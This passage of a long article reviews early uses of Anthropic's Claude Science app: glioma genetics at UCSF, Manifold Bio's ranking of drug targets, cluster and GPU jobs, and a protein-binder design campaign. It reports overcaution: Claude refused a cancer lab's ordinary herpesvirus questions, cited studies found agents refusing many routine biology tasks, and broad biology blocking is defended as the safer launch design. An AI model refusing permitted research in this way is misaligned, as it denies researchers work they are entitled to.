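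They worry most about fraud. Language models make it easy to produce convincing fake papers, and the number of retractions is already rising steeply. Researchers writing systematic reviews sometimes cite retracted papers unknowingly, and most of these reviews remain uncorrected a year after the researchers are told. If AI only speeds up conventional reviews, it could spread such errors faster too. A sub-agent that extracts a claim and a number from a fake paper will produce a database entry that looks just like the one for Study 412.

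The proposal is better suited to fields where many trials have measured the same outcome, such as whether a drug lowers blood pressure, because recalculating a result is straightforward. It is much harder in a field like predictive processing, where researchers disagree about what the experiments measure. Someone still has to write the argument, and may have to rethink it when an important study is discredited.

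Lecoq's pipeline could offer a compromise, because it already separates the evidence from the text. If a journal retracted Study 412, the team could delete the entry, redraw the figure and have a sub-agent revise the section. Anthropic has not said whether the template can do this or whether it checks for retractions.

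## How did a brain tumor lab at UCSF use it for genetic analysis?

Stephen Francis's lab used Claude Science to write analysis code, search databases and suggest next steps in its research on glioma, a type of brain tumor. According to Anthropic, Francis said one part of this work now takes roughly a tenth as long. Claude also refused to answer some of the lab's questions about viruses.

Gliomas begin in glial cells, which support neurons. They are the most common malignant tumors that start in the central nervous system, and many patients die of them, according to *Rare germline variants contribute to glioma predisposition* (2026), a study of patients in northern Sweden. Francis has a PhD in epidemiology, according to UCSF's *Stephen Francis, PhD, MS*, and studies why some people get glioma and others don't.

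Germline variants, the inherited differences in DNA present in every cell of the body, are part of the answer. A tumor also develops mutations that the patient did not inherit. Some germline variants are rare and do serious damage. In the Swedish study, 17.6% of 113 patients carried a harmful or probably harmful variant in one of 651 genes, and such variants were more common among them than in the general population. Other germline variants are common, and each changes the risk only slightly. Francis's lab studies how thousands of these small effects combine in one person.

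### Adding up small risks

The standard tool for this question is the polygenic risk score. Francis has worked on such scores before, but nobody has described the exact methods his lab used in Claude Science, so the formula is only background to what the app did:

risk score = (effect size₁ × copies₁) + (effect size₂ × copies₂) + … + (effect sizeₙ × copiesₙ)

People inherit one set of chromosomes from each parent, so they can carry zero, one or two copies of a variant. The effect size is how much each copy raises or lowers the risk, on a logarithmic scale. Here is an invented person with three invented variants:

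| Variant | Effect size per copy | Copies carried | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 1 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.10 | 2 | 0.20 |
| C | −0.10 | 1 | −0.10 |
| Total | | | 0.30 |

To turn the total back into odds, you raise the mathematical constant *e* (about 2.72) to the power of 0.30, which gives 1.35. This person's odds of glioma are 35% higher than those of someone with none of the three variants. The risk is still small. About 6 in 100,000 people get glioma each year. If that were the rate for people without the variants, this person's would be about 8 in 100,000.

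Finding the right effect sizes is harder than adding them up. Researchers usually start with a genome-wide association study, which compares the DNA of people with and without a disease to find variants that are more common in the patients. Such a study can flag a harmless variant because people tend to inherit it along with one that affects risk, as UCSF explains in an article about Francis's research. If people tended to inherit a harmless variant along with variant A, both might appear to have an effect of 0.20, and adding them would count the same risk twice.

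Glioma is also rare, so these studies have few patients and their estimates are noisy. In *Genome-wide polygenic risk scores predict risk of glioma and molecular subtypes*, which Francis co-wrote, Nakase, Guerra and colleagues (2024) addressed this by modeling more than 1 million common variants together. Their method pulls the estimated effects toward zero, especially those with little evidence.

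### What the lab used the app for

Francis told Mackenzie that he used Claude Science for coding support when analyzing very large genetic datasets. He praised it as his first experience with "a truly agentic AI that was made for my field", which also means he had little to compare it with.

The app also searched obscure databases for evidence to support the lab's genetic findings. An association study often links a stretch of DNA to a disease without showing which gene is responsible. Researchers then look for other evidence, such as whether a variant in that stretch changes the activity of a nearby gene in brain tissue. This evidence is spread across databases with different formats. If an agent can query them all, the lab doesn't have to learn to use each one. Neither Francis nor Anthropic has said which databases were useful, or for which findings.

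Searching for sources that support a finding can make a false one look true. Suppose an agent checks a false finding against 40 unrelated sources, each with a 5% chance of seeming to support it by coincidence. On average, two will seem to support it, and there is an 87% chance that at least one will. A summary that mentioned only those two would look convincing. The lab would also need to know about the other 38, which it could find in the app's log if it thought to check.

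Claude then listed possible next analyses, with references to explain each one. "Very often it'll get my top three that I'm thinking of," Francis said, and it would add a couple he had not thought of. The overlap suggests that Claude's ideas reflect usual practice in the field. The extra ideas are potentially more valuable, because Francis would have tried his own top three anyway. Some suggestions led nowhere, but he considers dead ends a normal part of science and said the app helped the team get through them much faster.

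There is no public count of how many of the extra ideas worked. Trying more ideas also makes a false result more likely to arise by chance, so a lab that gets through failed analyses quickly has to count them and require stronger evidence from the one that finally succeeds.

### One-tenth of the time

Anthropic wrote in its launch announcement that Claude Science enabled the lab to do "comprehensive germline workups across multiple approaches" in about a tenth of the time they used to take. It did not say what a workup includes or which approaches the lab used.

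An older study from the lab shows the kind of work involved. Guerra, Kachuri and colleagues (2021), with Francis as corresponding author, looked for links between glioma and inherited differences in how people respond to viruses. They used three datasets covering 3,418 patients and 8,156 people without glioma. For each dataset, they had to remove unreliable samples, estimate the variants that had not been measured directly, calculate the scores and fit the statistical models. They tested five scores, which required 15 models for overall glioma risk alone. They then repeated the analysis for different types of glioma and for patient survival.

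Much of this is the same code with small changes, which language models write quickly, so a lab that used to write and debug all of it by hand could plausibly save a lot of time. But it's unclear whether the one-tenth figure refers to researchers' working hours or to the time from start to finish, and whether the lab measured it or Francis estimated it. Even if this step became ten times faster, a whole project would speed up by less than that.

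Anthropic also said that Francis's group "independently validated" the results, and that this confirmed the app's analyses were fast and robust. The group was checking its own work, so "independently" can only mean independently of the app. Anthropic does not say which results the group checked, how it checked them or whether it found any errors. The lab does not appear to have published the analyses, even as a preprint, and UCSF does not appear to have described them.

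The method matters because different checks catch different mistakes. A common mistake in polygenic scores is counting the wrong version of a variant. A data file may record how many copies a person has of one version, while the published effect size applies to the other. If this happened with variant B in the example, the person's two copies would be counted as zero and the total would fall from 0.30 to 0.10. That total wouldn't look wrong, and rerunning the script would reproduce it. But a colleague who wrote the calculation from scratch would probably get 0.30 and look for the cause of the difference.

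Even two correct calculations can agree on a pattern that exists only by chance in one group of patients. To rule that out, the lab would have to test the result in other patients.

The lab was in a good position to check the app because the project had started before Claude Science existed. It had been publishing on related questions for years. For example, *Functional germline variants in DNA damage repair pathways* (Guerra, Wendt and colleagues, 2023) linked inherited variants to how long glioma patients survived after treatment with the chemotherapy drug temozolomide. The lab could have given Claude an analysis it had already done by hand and compared the answers. That would be a good test as long as the old answer was unpublished, since Claude can search the literature.

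Francis also said that accuracy improved noticeably after testers asked for the "replication" button, which suggests that the early output needed checking.

### Why a brain tumor lab asks about herpesviruses

In 1997, Margaret Wrensch, an epidemiologist at UCSF, found that people who had had chickenpox were less likely to get glioma. Varicella zoster, the virus that causes chickenpox and shingles, is a herpesvirus. Later studies found the same pattern. *History of chickenpox in glioma risk* compared 4,533 glioma patients with 4,171 other people in five countries and found that a history of chickenpox was associated with a 21% lower risk, with a wide uncertainty range of 4% to 35%.

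Nobody knows why, but one theory is that antibodies against the virus also recognize glioma cells, according to the review *The Role of Viruses in the Glioma Tumor Microenvironment*. Patients with glioblastoma, the most aggressive common glioma, also tend to have lower levels of these antibodies than other people. But the low levels could be a result of the cancer, if the tumor or its treatment weakens the immune system.

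Researchers can avoid this problem by using genetics, because people inherit their DNA before any tumor appears. If people with genes for a strong antibody response get glioma less often, the cancer can't have caused the difference in their genes. But those genes might still affect glioma in some way that has nothing to do with the virus.

The 2021 study was based on this idea. The team used the same kind of weighted sum as a polygenic risk score to predict how strongly a person's immune system responds to a viral protein. People with a stronger predicted response to one protein of the Epstein-Barr virus, another herpesvirus, had about 6% lower odds of glioma for each standard deviation in the score. The researchers called the evidence for their scores only suggestive.

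A variant of an immune gene was associated with 15% lower odds. This result was firmer because it remained statistically significant after the team corrected for testing 77 such variants. The team could not build a score for the chickenpox virus because too few usable variants predict the response to it.

Francis has since received a grant from the US National Institutes of Health to find the genetic factors behind the chickenpox link. His group planned to screen people's immune responses to many common viruses to see whether other herpesviruses show the same pattern. It also planned to sequence the region of the genome that varies most between people, which contains many immune genes. Francis told UCSF that the findings could suggest that existing herpes drugs or the live shingles vaccine might help some glioma patients.

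A lab with these plans would naturally ask Claude about herpesviruses and brain tumors. For example, it might ask which viral proteins provoke the strongest antibody response, or which human genes affect that response.

### The refused prompts

Mackenzie reports that Claude refused some of these prompts, in line with its biosecurity rules. Francis said he understood why Anthropic wanted to be careful but found the restrictions too stifling. "We're not doing anything that's biosecurity-related in the slightest," he said.

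The lab's published work supports him. It is mostly about human genes and patients' immune responses, and most adults already carry at least one herpesvirus. But the refused prompts are not public, and neither is their number or how much work the refusals delayed.

Anthropic gives its reasons in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Claude Fable 5 is more capable than the Opus models and can outperform experts on some complex biological tasks. Anthropic's tests suggest it could give someone trying to build a biological weapon abilities they could not find elsewhere. The same knowledge can be used for medicine or for weapons. To make a live vaccine, for instance, scientists have to grow the pathogen that causes the disease they want to prevent. Anthropic adds that sophisticated attackers know how to make dangerous work look like ordinary research, so a harmless-sounding explanation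 is weak evidence that the work is safe.

Smaller AI systems called classifiers therefore check requests and answers for restricted biology. Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers to block almost all biology at launch, knowing this would frustrate legitimate users. It argued that misuse could be catastrophic and that waiting for more precise classifiers would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months.

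This argument is reasonable for a new and unusually capable model, but it applies less clearly to Francis's case. It isn't public which model refused his team's prompts, but it was probably an Opus model, because the app could run on Claude Opus 4.8 at launch and a blocked request to Fable 5 goes to a weaker model instead of ending in a refusal. Anthropic has had extra biology protections on its models since Claude Opus 4, and Anthropic (2025) described the original ones as "narrowly focused". If the protections his team encountered were also narrow, ordinary questions about glioma should have passed.

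Other biologists have the same problem. Wintermute (2026) and 15 co-authors gave AI agents 61 routine biology tasks adapted from published research and 46 fictional tasks that looked like real research but concealed a hazard. They tested 16 combinations of models and the software around them. Depending on the combination, the agents refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the hazardous ones. Many combinations refused routine tasks at least as often as hazardous ones.

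Most of the refusals came from the AI providers' filters, which act before the agent starts to reason about the task. A filter can therefore block a question about herpesviruses that the agent might have understood, from the rest of the project, to concern antibody genes in cancer patients. The results support Francis's complaint that the restrictions block harmless research. They don't show that the filters are useless, because the hazardous tasks were designed to look innocent, and a filter may do much better against an openly dangerous request.

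### What Anthropic changed

On August 7, Anthropic announced that it had rewritten the rules for Fable 5's classifier and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's own tests, Fable 5 then passed about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model. The change mostly helped healthcare professionals and people asking about lab results, symptoms or schoolwork.

The change probably did little for Francis, because requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Claude Opus 5. Anthropic said Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research. Three weeks later, *Expanding support for scientists* confirmed that researchers in biology and chemistry were still limited to Opus-class models.

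Anthropic's other approach, the Life Sciences Verification Program, checks who users are and gives professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards that permit more biology. It looks more useful to a lab like Francis's, because it covers the Opus models and because a filter can't determine from one question whether the user runs a brain tumor lab.

Anthropic has also worked with the US government on access to its Mythos-class models for life-science research, and had enrolled the first participants by late August. It is not public whether Francis's lab has joined either program, or whether Claude would now answer the prompts it refused.

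## How did Manifold Bio use it to choose drug targets?

Manifold Bio used Claude Science to choose the targets for its latest experiments, according to Anthropic. The targets are proteins on the surface of cells that the company's drugs attach to in order to reach a particular tissue. Claude Science assessed the candidates on three criteria and ranked them using what Manifold had learned from its own data. Neither company appears to have published the targets or the experimental results.

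### Testing many binders in one animal

Manifold is a Boston company that designs drugs to collect in one organ or type of cell and spare the rest of the body. Each drug needs a binder, a protein designed or selected to attach to a particular target molecule. If the target is mostly on the blood vessels of the brain, for example, the binder can carry a drug there. According to BioCentury's *Manifold Bio* (2025), Roche is working with Manifold to get drugs across the blood-brain barrier, the layer of tightly joined cells that keeps most large molecules out of the brain.

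A binder that sticks to its target in a test tube may still end up in the wrong organ, so companies test binders in animals. This is slow because a typical study can test only about five molecules, according to the Wyss Institute's *Multiplexed Protein Binding and Barcoding Platform for Drug Development*, which describes how Manifold's founders developed their method at Harvard. Manifold once had 50 antibodies for Alzheimer's disease to compare, and testing them separately would have taken more than 500 monkeys, according to The Century of Biology's *Manifold Bio*, a 2025 essay written with the founders' help.

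Manifold gives each binder a barcode, a small protein tag that identifies it. The company can then put a mixture of binders into one animal and take samples from its organs. To read the tags, it uses a set of antibodies that each recognize one tag and carry a matching piece of DNA. Counting the DNA shows how much of each binder is in each organ. For example, if binder 17 is meant to reach the brain, most of the DNA for its tag should come from the brain samples and very little from the liver.

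The Century of Biology reported that Manifold could screen more than 100,000 antibodies in one animal experiment. Anthropic puts the figure at "millions of candidate binders", also in a living body. Manifold may have scaled up since 2025, but its two best-known experiments with a million designs took place outside the body.

Manifold Bio described one of them in *mBER*, a 2025 preprint about designing small antibodies, which found successful designs for 45% of 145 targets. The other was a March 2026 study with NVIDIA of that company's binder-design model, Proteina-Complexa. Manifold announced that it had tested 1 million designs against 127 targets and found specific binders for 68% of the targets.

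*Latent Generative Search unlocks de novo Design of Untapped Biomolecular Interactions* (Didi, Reidenbach and colleagues, 2026) reports that NVIDIA's model produced at least one working binder for 86 targets, which is the 68%. For 74 targets, or 58% of the total, it produced a binder that attached only to the intended target. NVIDIA's model made 467,176 of the million designs, which also included some from competing methods. The team tested the designs with phage display, which uses viruses that carry the designed proteins on their surface. This shows what a protein sticks to, but not where it would go in an animal.

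This study is background to Manifold's use of Claude Science, not a result of it. NVIDIA's model and competing models designed the proteins, and Manifold's announcement doesn't mention Claude Science. The app can also help with design, as Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* describes, but Manifold reportedly used it to choose targets.

### What makes a good target

Once a company can make binders for most of the targets it tries, it has to decide which targets are worth trying. IFP's *The Deliverome Project* (2026), an essay announcing a nonprofit project to measure surface proteins, gives the example of RNA interference, a way to switch off disease-causing genes. For more than a decade, drugs that used it worked in a dish but failed in the body. Then scientists found a surface protein that is almost only on liver cells and pulls its cargo inside within minutes. Nearly all approved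 RNA interference drugs still treat diseases in the liver, because researchers have not found such a good target elsewhere.

There are about 2,300 human surface proteins to consider, according to The Deliverome Project, the same nonprofit's website. But more than 80% of the antibody-drug conjugates (antibodies carrying a drug) in development target the same 11, according to IFP.

Anthropic says Manifold's three criteria were surface expression, trafficking and safety, but does not define them. In this field, surface expression usually means how much of the protein is on the outside of cells, where a binder can reach it. The protein's gene activity is only a rough guide to this. For example, the albumin gene is very active in the liver, but liver cells release albumin into the blood, so a binder for it would not concentrate in the liver.

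A receptor is a surface protein that binds other molecules, and trafficking is where it carries them. Some receptors take their cargo into the cell quickly, while others leave it on the surface for a long time. Once inside, the cargo may go to the lysosome, where enzymes break it down, or back to the surface. The best route depends on the drug. A drug that silences a gene has to get inside the cell and stay intact, but one meant for the brain has to pass all the way through the cells of the blood vessel wall.

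Safety depends partly on where else in the body the receptor is found, because the drug could collect there too. It also depends on what the receptor normally does, since a binder could interfere with that function.

Few receptors do well on all three. The transferrin receptor, which brings iron into cells, takes up cargo fast enough that approved drugs use it, but many tissues have it. CD45 is mostly limited to immune cells, but IFP says drug developers have made little use of it because it takes up cargo too slowly.

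### How the ranking worked

Claude Science assessed each combination of tissue and target on the three criteria. A receptor can be a good choice for one tissue and a bad one for another, so Manifold needed a separate ranking for each tissue.

The first job was to gather the evidence, and there is much more of it for some criteria than for others. Public databases cover where proteins are found, but IFP says even the best ones give only rough estimates of how much is on the cell surface. Many of their measurements rely on antibodies that nobody has fully validated. There is no comprehensive database for how well receptors take up cargo, and no standard way to measure it. Claude would have had to piece this together from individual papers or use Manifold's own results. (IFP's essay is also an appeal for partners to collect the missing data, and Anthropic is one of the project's early collaborators,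 but the gap seems real.)

Claude Science then ranked the candidates using criteria that Manifold had learned from its own data. These criteria aren't public, but a hypothetical example shows how a company could learn one. Suppose it has tested binders for 40 receptors in mice, and 12 of them delivered their cargo to the right tissue. Of the 20 receptors with the highest expression in public databases, 7 worked, compared with 5 of the other 20. But of the 20 that take up cargo fastest, 11 worked, compared with 1 of the other 20. The company would conclude that uptake speed predicts success much better than the public expression data, and would give it more weight.

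The weights can decide which target wins. In this invented example, the company wants to reach fat tissue and has scored three receptors from 0 to 10, with a higher safety score meaning a safer target:

| Receptor | Surface expression | Trafficking | Safety | Average, equal weights | Average, safety counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 9 | 3 | 7.0 | 6.0 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 8 | 6.7 | 7.0 |
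| C | 9 | 2 | 8 | 6.3 | 6.8 |

Receptor A is plentiful in fat and takes up cargo quickly, but it is also common in the heart. It ranks first when all the criteria have equal weight. If the company counted safety twice because an earlier drug program had failed when its binder damaged another organ, Receptor A's average would be (9 + 9 + 3 + 3) ÷ 4 = 6.0, and it would drop from first to last. Receptor B, which is safe but mediocre on the other two criteria, would be the best choice.

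The example also shows that an average can hide a serious weakness. Receptor C takes up hardly any cargo, which could make it useless for a drug that has to get into cells, yet it comes second when safety counts twice. A company could avoid this by rejecting any receptor that scores below 4 on any criterion, which would leave only B. Anthropic does not say whether Manifold used weights, cutoffs or written guidance that Claude had to interpret. Written guidance would be the hardest to check, because Claude might not apply it the same way to every target.

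### How much came from the app?

According to Anthropic, Manifold said that Claude Science differed from a general coding assistant because it could handle the whole job, from collecting suitable evidence to judging the targets, while drawing on the company's earlier programs. Anthropic doesn't name the coding assistant or say whether Manifold tried both on the same task.

The app's clearest contribution is gathering the data. Because it has built-in connectors, Manifold's scientists did not have to write and maintain code for each public database, which could save a lot of work on a ranking that covers many tissues and targets.

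Manifold set the rules for what counts as a good target, and Claude judged the evidence. For example, Claude had to decide whether an uptake experiment in cancer cells is useful evidence about healthy fat. That ability comes from the Claude models, which also run Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code, so it isn't specific to Claude Science.

Manifold also supplied the context of past programs, which does not come with the app. Manifold would have had to add it as a skill or through a connector. Anthropic says that general AI assistants typically can't keep track of what happened in a previous session, but this is less true of coding assistants, since Claude Code can also load saved instructions and connect to outside data.

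So the comparison is probably stronger evidence that the app is convenient than that it chooses better targets. Manifold could test this by giving both tools the same criteria and databases and having them rank 50 targets that the company has already tested in animals but not written about publicly. The criteria would have to come from other targets, because criteria based on these 50 would already reflect some of the results. If the two rankings predicted the animal results equally well, the app's advantage would be the time it saved on setup.

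For other companies, the most important part of Manifold's account may be its use of animal data that isn't public. A startup without such data could use Claude Science to collect the same public evidence, but it would have to guess how much weight to give each criterion.

### No published test of the choices

As of early December 2026, there is no public evidence on whether Claude Science chose good targets. Manifold does not appear to have made its own statement about this use of the app, and the testimonial from its computational biologist, Mike Nichols, is about making figures. News coverage also relies on Anthropic. The Next Web's *Anthropic launches Claude Science, an AI workbench for the lab*, for example, attributes the case to the company. The whole account therefore comes from one paragraph by Anthropic, which sells the app, and that paragraph omits how many targets Claude Science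 ranked and how often Manifold's scientists overruled it.

Manifold is unusually well placed to test the choices because its experiments measure where binders go. The results would need to be compared with how well its scientists choose targets without the app. For example, having 60 of 100 chosen targets deliver their cargo to the right tissue would be impressive if the scientists usually managed 30.

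A target might also fail because of its binder. In the NVIDIA study, the model found no working binder for 41 of the 127 targets, even in a test tube. If Manifold had tested those 41 in animals, they would have looked like bad targets, though some might have been excellent.

Criteria learned mostly from brain experiments may also be unsuitable for fat, where a drug doesn't have to cross the blood-brain barrier. Manifold has concentrated on the brain since late 2023, and The Century of Biology names fat as a promising next tissue.

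Still, this seems a sensible job to give to an AI system. When hundreds of targets share one experiment, a few bad choices do little harm, and the animal tests will reveal them. Good targets that the app wrongly rejected are harder to notice, because nobody tests them. Manifold could look for these by adding 20 randomly chosen low-ranked targets to each experiment.

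## Was it used for heavy computation?

No named outside team appears to have published an account of running a GPU-scale job in Claude Science during early access. (GPUs, or graphics processing units, are chips that do many calculations at once, and large biology models usually need them.) The best-documented heavy use is Anthropic's own campaign to design protein binders, but it is unclear whether that took place before the launch.

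### What the app does with a large job

Predicting the structures of 500 proteins would take far too long on a laptop, so a lab might use a computing cluster. Many clusters run Slurm, a scheduler that decides when and where each job runs. To use it by hand, a researcher writes a batch script that specifies the number of processors, the maximum running time and the part of the cluster to use, as the University of Virginia explains. The researcher then submits the script, checks the queue, reads the logs and collects the results, following steps like those in Columbia University's *HPC Slurm Job Usage*. If the researcher requested too little memory, the job may fail overnight, and the researcher has to fix the script and submit it again.

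Claude Science can do most of this. After the user adds the cluster, the app looks up its processors, memory, GPUs and scheduler. Claude writes the script, and the app shows it to the user for approval. The app then copies the script and input files to the cluster and submits the job. BioTeam's *Connecting Compute To Claude Science* (2026), an account by a scientific computing consultancy, says Claude doesn't have to wait for the job, because the app checks on it in the background and notifies Claude when it finishes. The job continues even if the laptop loses its connection. If it fails, Claude can read the output, correct the script and propose another attempt.

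Some defaults could surprise a new user. Cluster jobs have a 30-minute limit unless the user asks for longer, and files over about 100 MB stay on the cluster. Jobs also run outside the app's sandbox with all the user's permissions, so a faulty script could delete anything the user could. The approval card protects against this only if the user reads and understands the script.

BioTeam wrote on launch day that the app also supported two other schedulers, PBS and LSF, but Anthropic later wrote that the app does not submit jobs to them. BioTeam had asked Claude Science to list its own capabilities, which may explain the discrepancy.

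For a job on GPUs rented from Modal, the approval card shows the machine type and the maximum billable time. Anthropic warns that there is no overall spending limit and that closing the app does not stop the job. By default, 10 containers (separate rented environments) can run at once for up to 12 hours each. If each used one H100, a powerful NVIDIA GPU, at about $4 an hour, the bill could reach about $480.

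### What outside users reported

In the launch announcement, Anthropic listed protein structure prediction among the tasks researchers had tried in beta. It did not say who did it, how many proteins they studied or what hardware they used.

None of the three featured cases clearly involved GPUs. Francis's lab analyzed very large genetic datasets and may well have used a cluster, but neither Francis nor Anthropic mentions one. Lecoq's agents read thousands of papers, which takes a lot of computing power, but the Claude models run on Anthropic's servers. Manifold's ranking of drug targets could have been mostly database searches.

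In July, after the launch, BioTeam reported connecting the app to a private cluster on Amazon's cloud and writing a skill to run chemistry software from the company Schrödinger. This suggests that job management works outside Anthropic, but setting up clusters is BioTeam's business, and an ordinary lab might find it harder.

### Anthropic's protein-binder campaign

Anthropic tested whether Claude could design protein binders from scratch without an expert making decisions along the way. It published the results on August 18 in a blog post, *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (Anthropic, 2026), and in a technical report by an employee, *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026). The report lists Claude Science as its first author, and Claude also analyzed the data and drafted the text.

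Shanehsazzadeh chose the targets, wrote a prompt of about 16,000 words and supplied a Modal account. Claude then did the following for each target:

1. It researched the target and chose which part of its surface to bind.
2. It installed open-source design tools and used them to generate possible protein shapes.
3. It used other tools to find amino-acid sequences that should fold into those shapes.
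4. It scored the designs with models that predict how two proteins fit together, then tried to improve the best ones.
5. It delivered 30 designs, ranked from most to least promising.

During the runs, a person approved access requests and sometimes told Claude to resume after a session had died, but gave no scientific advice.

In multi-target mode, Claude worked on 14 targets in one 48-hour session and could spend up to $50,000 on GPUs, about $3,600 per target. In single-target mode, each target had its own 24-hour session and up to $10,000 for GPUs, enough for about 2,500 hours on an H100. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model with restricted access, each ran one multi-target campaign. Mythos Preview also ran single-target campaigns on all 16 targets, and Opus 4.8 ran them on three.

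These limits add up to $290,000, not including the cost of running Claude or the cost of the laboratory tests. The tests probably cost more than $100,000, according to Horsman (2026) in *Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design. That's Kind of the Point*.

Anthropic usually counts 15 targets, while Adaptyv, one of the two companies that tested the designs, starts with 16. The extra target is the mature form of GDF-8, a protein that limits muscle growth. It clumped together during the tests, so neither company could tell whether the designs bound to it. Anthropic therefore left out the 120 designs for it and reported on the other 1,320. The remaining 15 targets include the inactive, latent form of GDF-8.

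### What the laboratory tests found

Anthropic paid Adaptyv Bio in Switzerland and Twist Bioscience in California to make and test the proteins. Both companies attached the designs to a sensor, passed the target over them at several concentrations, and measured how much of it stuck. Neither knew which model had produced a design or how Claude had ranked it.

Overall, 354 of the 1,320 designs bound to their targets, a hit rate of 27%. Shanehsazzadeh wrote the rule for combining the two companies' data after both had reported, which left some room to choose a favorable one. But the rule made little difference, because Adaptyv alone counted 336 binders.

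| Campaign | Targets with usable data | Designs that bound | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, multi-target | 13 | 88 of 390 | 22.6% |
| Mythos Preview, multi-target | 13 | 104 of 390 | 26.7% |
| Mythos Preview, single-target | 15 | 158 of 450 | 35.1% |
| Opus 4.8, single-target | 2 | 4 of 90 | 4.4% |

The last row is not a fair comparison because it covers only two difficult targets. It also includes 30 extra designs that Claude made but Shanehsazzadeh selected.

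On the 13 targets that Mythos Preview attempted in both modes, 143 of its designs bound when it worked on one target at a time, compared with 104 when it worked on several at once. But the single-target sessions had 2.8 times the GPU budget per target, so the improvement may have come from the extra computing rather than the narrower focus.

The choice of target mattered much more:

| Target | What it is | Designs that bound |
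|---|---|---|
| TREM2 | Receptor on immune cells | 72 of 90 |
| VEGF-A | Growth factor for blood vessels | 54 of 90 |
| IL-7Rα | Receptor on immune cells | 49 of 90 |
| RBX1 | Protein that helps cells destroy other proteins | 28 of 90 |
| Nipah G | Surface protein of the Nipah virus | 19 of 90 |
| Latent GDF-8 | Inactive form of a muscle-growth regulator | 14 of 60 |
| TNFα | Signal that causes inflammation | 12 of 150 |
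| EGFR | Receptor for growth signals | 10 of 90 |
| BBF-14 | Artificial protein | 3 of 90 |
| 15-PGDH | Enzyme | 1 of 30 |
| MBP | Bacterial protein | 0 of 90 |
| PD-L1, TrkA, BHRF1 and SpCas9 | Two receptors, a viral protein and a gene-editing enzyme | 92 of 360 |

Neither model was better on every target. Opus 4.8 designed all 12 of the TNFα binders, while all 60 of Mythos Preview's attempts failed. On latent GDF-8, 14 of Mythos Preview's 30 designs bound, but none of Opus 4.8's 30 did. Each campaign ran only once and the models chose different mixes of tools, so these gaps may not reflect a lasting difference between the models.

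Six of the targets had also featured in Adaptyv's public design competitions. For one of them, RBX1, Adaptyv tested Claude's best design and the competition winner on the same plate. Claude's design had a binding strength of 3.9 nanomolar, compared with 45 for the winner. This figure is roughly the concentration at which half the binding sites are occupied, so lower is better. Combining the 3.9 measurement with others gives 7.0 for Claude's design, which is still much stronger than the winner.

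Adaptyv wrote that Claude surpassed the hit rates of all its competitions, but Shanehsazzadeh was more cautious. Claude's hit rate was clearly higher on four of the six targets, but on EGFR and 15-PGDH the difference could easily be due to chance. The 15-PGDH comparison is between one success in 30 designs and one in 106. Claude's reading list also included reports or results from four of the competitions, which the original entrants could not have seen. No human experts attempted the same targets with the same tools and budget.

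The tests measured only binding. A protein can bind TNFα without blocking inflammation, and nobody has tested whether these designs have useful effects in cells or animals.

### Did the campaign take place before the launch?

Anthropic has not published the dates of the runs. They probably took place no earlier than June, because Claude used ESMFold2, a structure-prediction model released around then. Rosetta Commons' *Biohub releases open source models that utilize evolution to design disease target binders* (2026), dated June 9, covers the release. The laboratory results were ready by August 18, and making and testing proteins takes weeks. That leaves a window from about early June to late July, with the launch in the middle.

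July seems somewhat more likely, because Anthropic first had to benchmark ESMFold2, and it revised the prompt over several test campaigns before the ones it reported. But three weeks in June might have been enough, so the public evidence is inconclusive.

Anthropic had done similar work before the launch. When it announced Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, it described a study in which the model chose binding sites and ran design tools for 14 targets without human help. Anthropic said nine of the targets yielded strong candidates for drug design. The announcement does not mention Claude Science, so the study may not have used the app.

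### The app, the models and the tools

The open-source tools account for much of the hit rate. In *Anthropic has not solved the peptide-binder design problem*, Wilke (2026) attributes Claude's advantage over human designers mainly to ESMFold2, citing the protein designer Brandon Frenz. Few people were using ESMFold2 yet, and Claude used it to score designs because the prompt specified it.

Anthropic's own benchmark supports this explanation. Shanehsazzadeh used Claude Science to test scoring models on 3,532 existing designs whose laboratory results were known. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a fast version of ESMFold2 scored 0.62 at picking out the binders, compared with 0.55 for the better-known AlphaFold 3. In the campaign, Claude's final rankings were about as good as the prediction scores they were largely based on. Its judgment therefore seems to have added little to the ranking, though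 it still had to choose the binding sites and get the tools to work together.

Horsman considers this coordination the real innovation, because people who aren't protein designers can now direct specialist tools in ordinary language. But the prompt contained a lot of expertise. About a third of it was scientific guidance, and the rest covered practical matters like pacing the budget, supervising sub-agents and checking results. Anthropic had revised the practical instructions until Claude could reliably work for 24 to 48 hours. Someone who opened the app and just asked for a binder might get much worse results, although anyone can now start from the published prompt.

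The campaign supports Anthropic's claim that the app can scale an analysis to hundreds of GPUs. Using the whole multi-target budget in 48 hours would take an average of about 260 H100s. The app also gave Claude a way to start sub-agents and run jobs on Modal. Claude Code can also run many agents, but nobody has published a test of it with the same prompt, models and budget, so how much Claude Science improved the results is unknown.

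Anthropic also had help that most labs wouldn't have had. Shanehsazzadeh thanks Tarashansky (the lead developer of Claude Science) and a colleague for improving the app. An outside lab that had a problem with it would probably have had to work around the problem or wait for an update.

Cost is another obstacle. Anthropic acknowledged in *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (September 2026) that the campaign had used more resources than most protein designers have. It also reported that a research model working in Claude Science had sped up more than 30 open-source biology models about fourfold on average. If a whole campaign sped up that much, $10,000 of GPU time would fall to about $2,500. According to Wilke, Frenz thought Claude had wasted a lot of computing, so labs might also manage with less.

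## How were its results checked, and what errors were found?

Early users relied on both the app's automated checks and their own. Lecoq's team found occasional mistakes in the AI-written reviews, and Francis's group validated its genetic results separately. But nobody appears to have published how often Claude Science was wrong.

A result can be wrong in several ways. Suppose Claude reports that a gene is twice as active in tumors as in healthy tissue. A colleague might ask where the number came from, whether the code calculated it correctly, and whether it made sense to compare those samples. If the tumor samples came from older patients, age could explain the difference even if the number was easy to trace and correctly calculated.

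| Question | Provenance record | Reviewer agent |
|---|---|---|
| Can someone trace the result to its code and source? | Yes, for work done in the app | Flags numbers with no clear source |
| Did the code compute it correctly? | Gives a person what they need to check | Compares claims with the record, but doesn't rerun the code |
| Was it the right analysis? | Shows the method, but doesn't evaluate it | Flags conclusions that don't follow from the method, but doesn't judge the choice of method |

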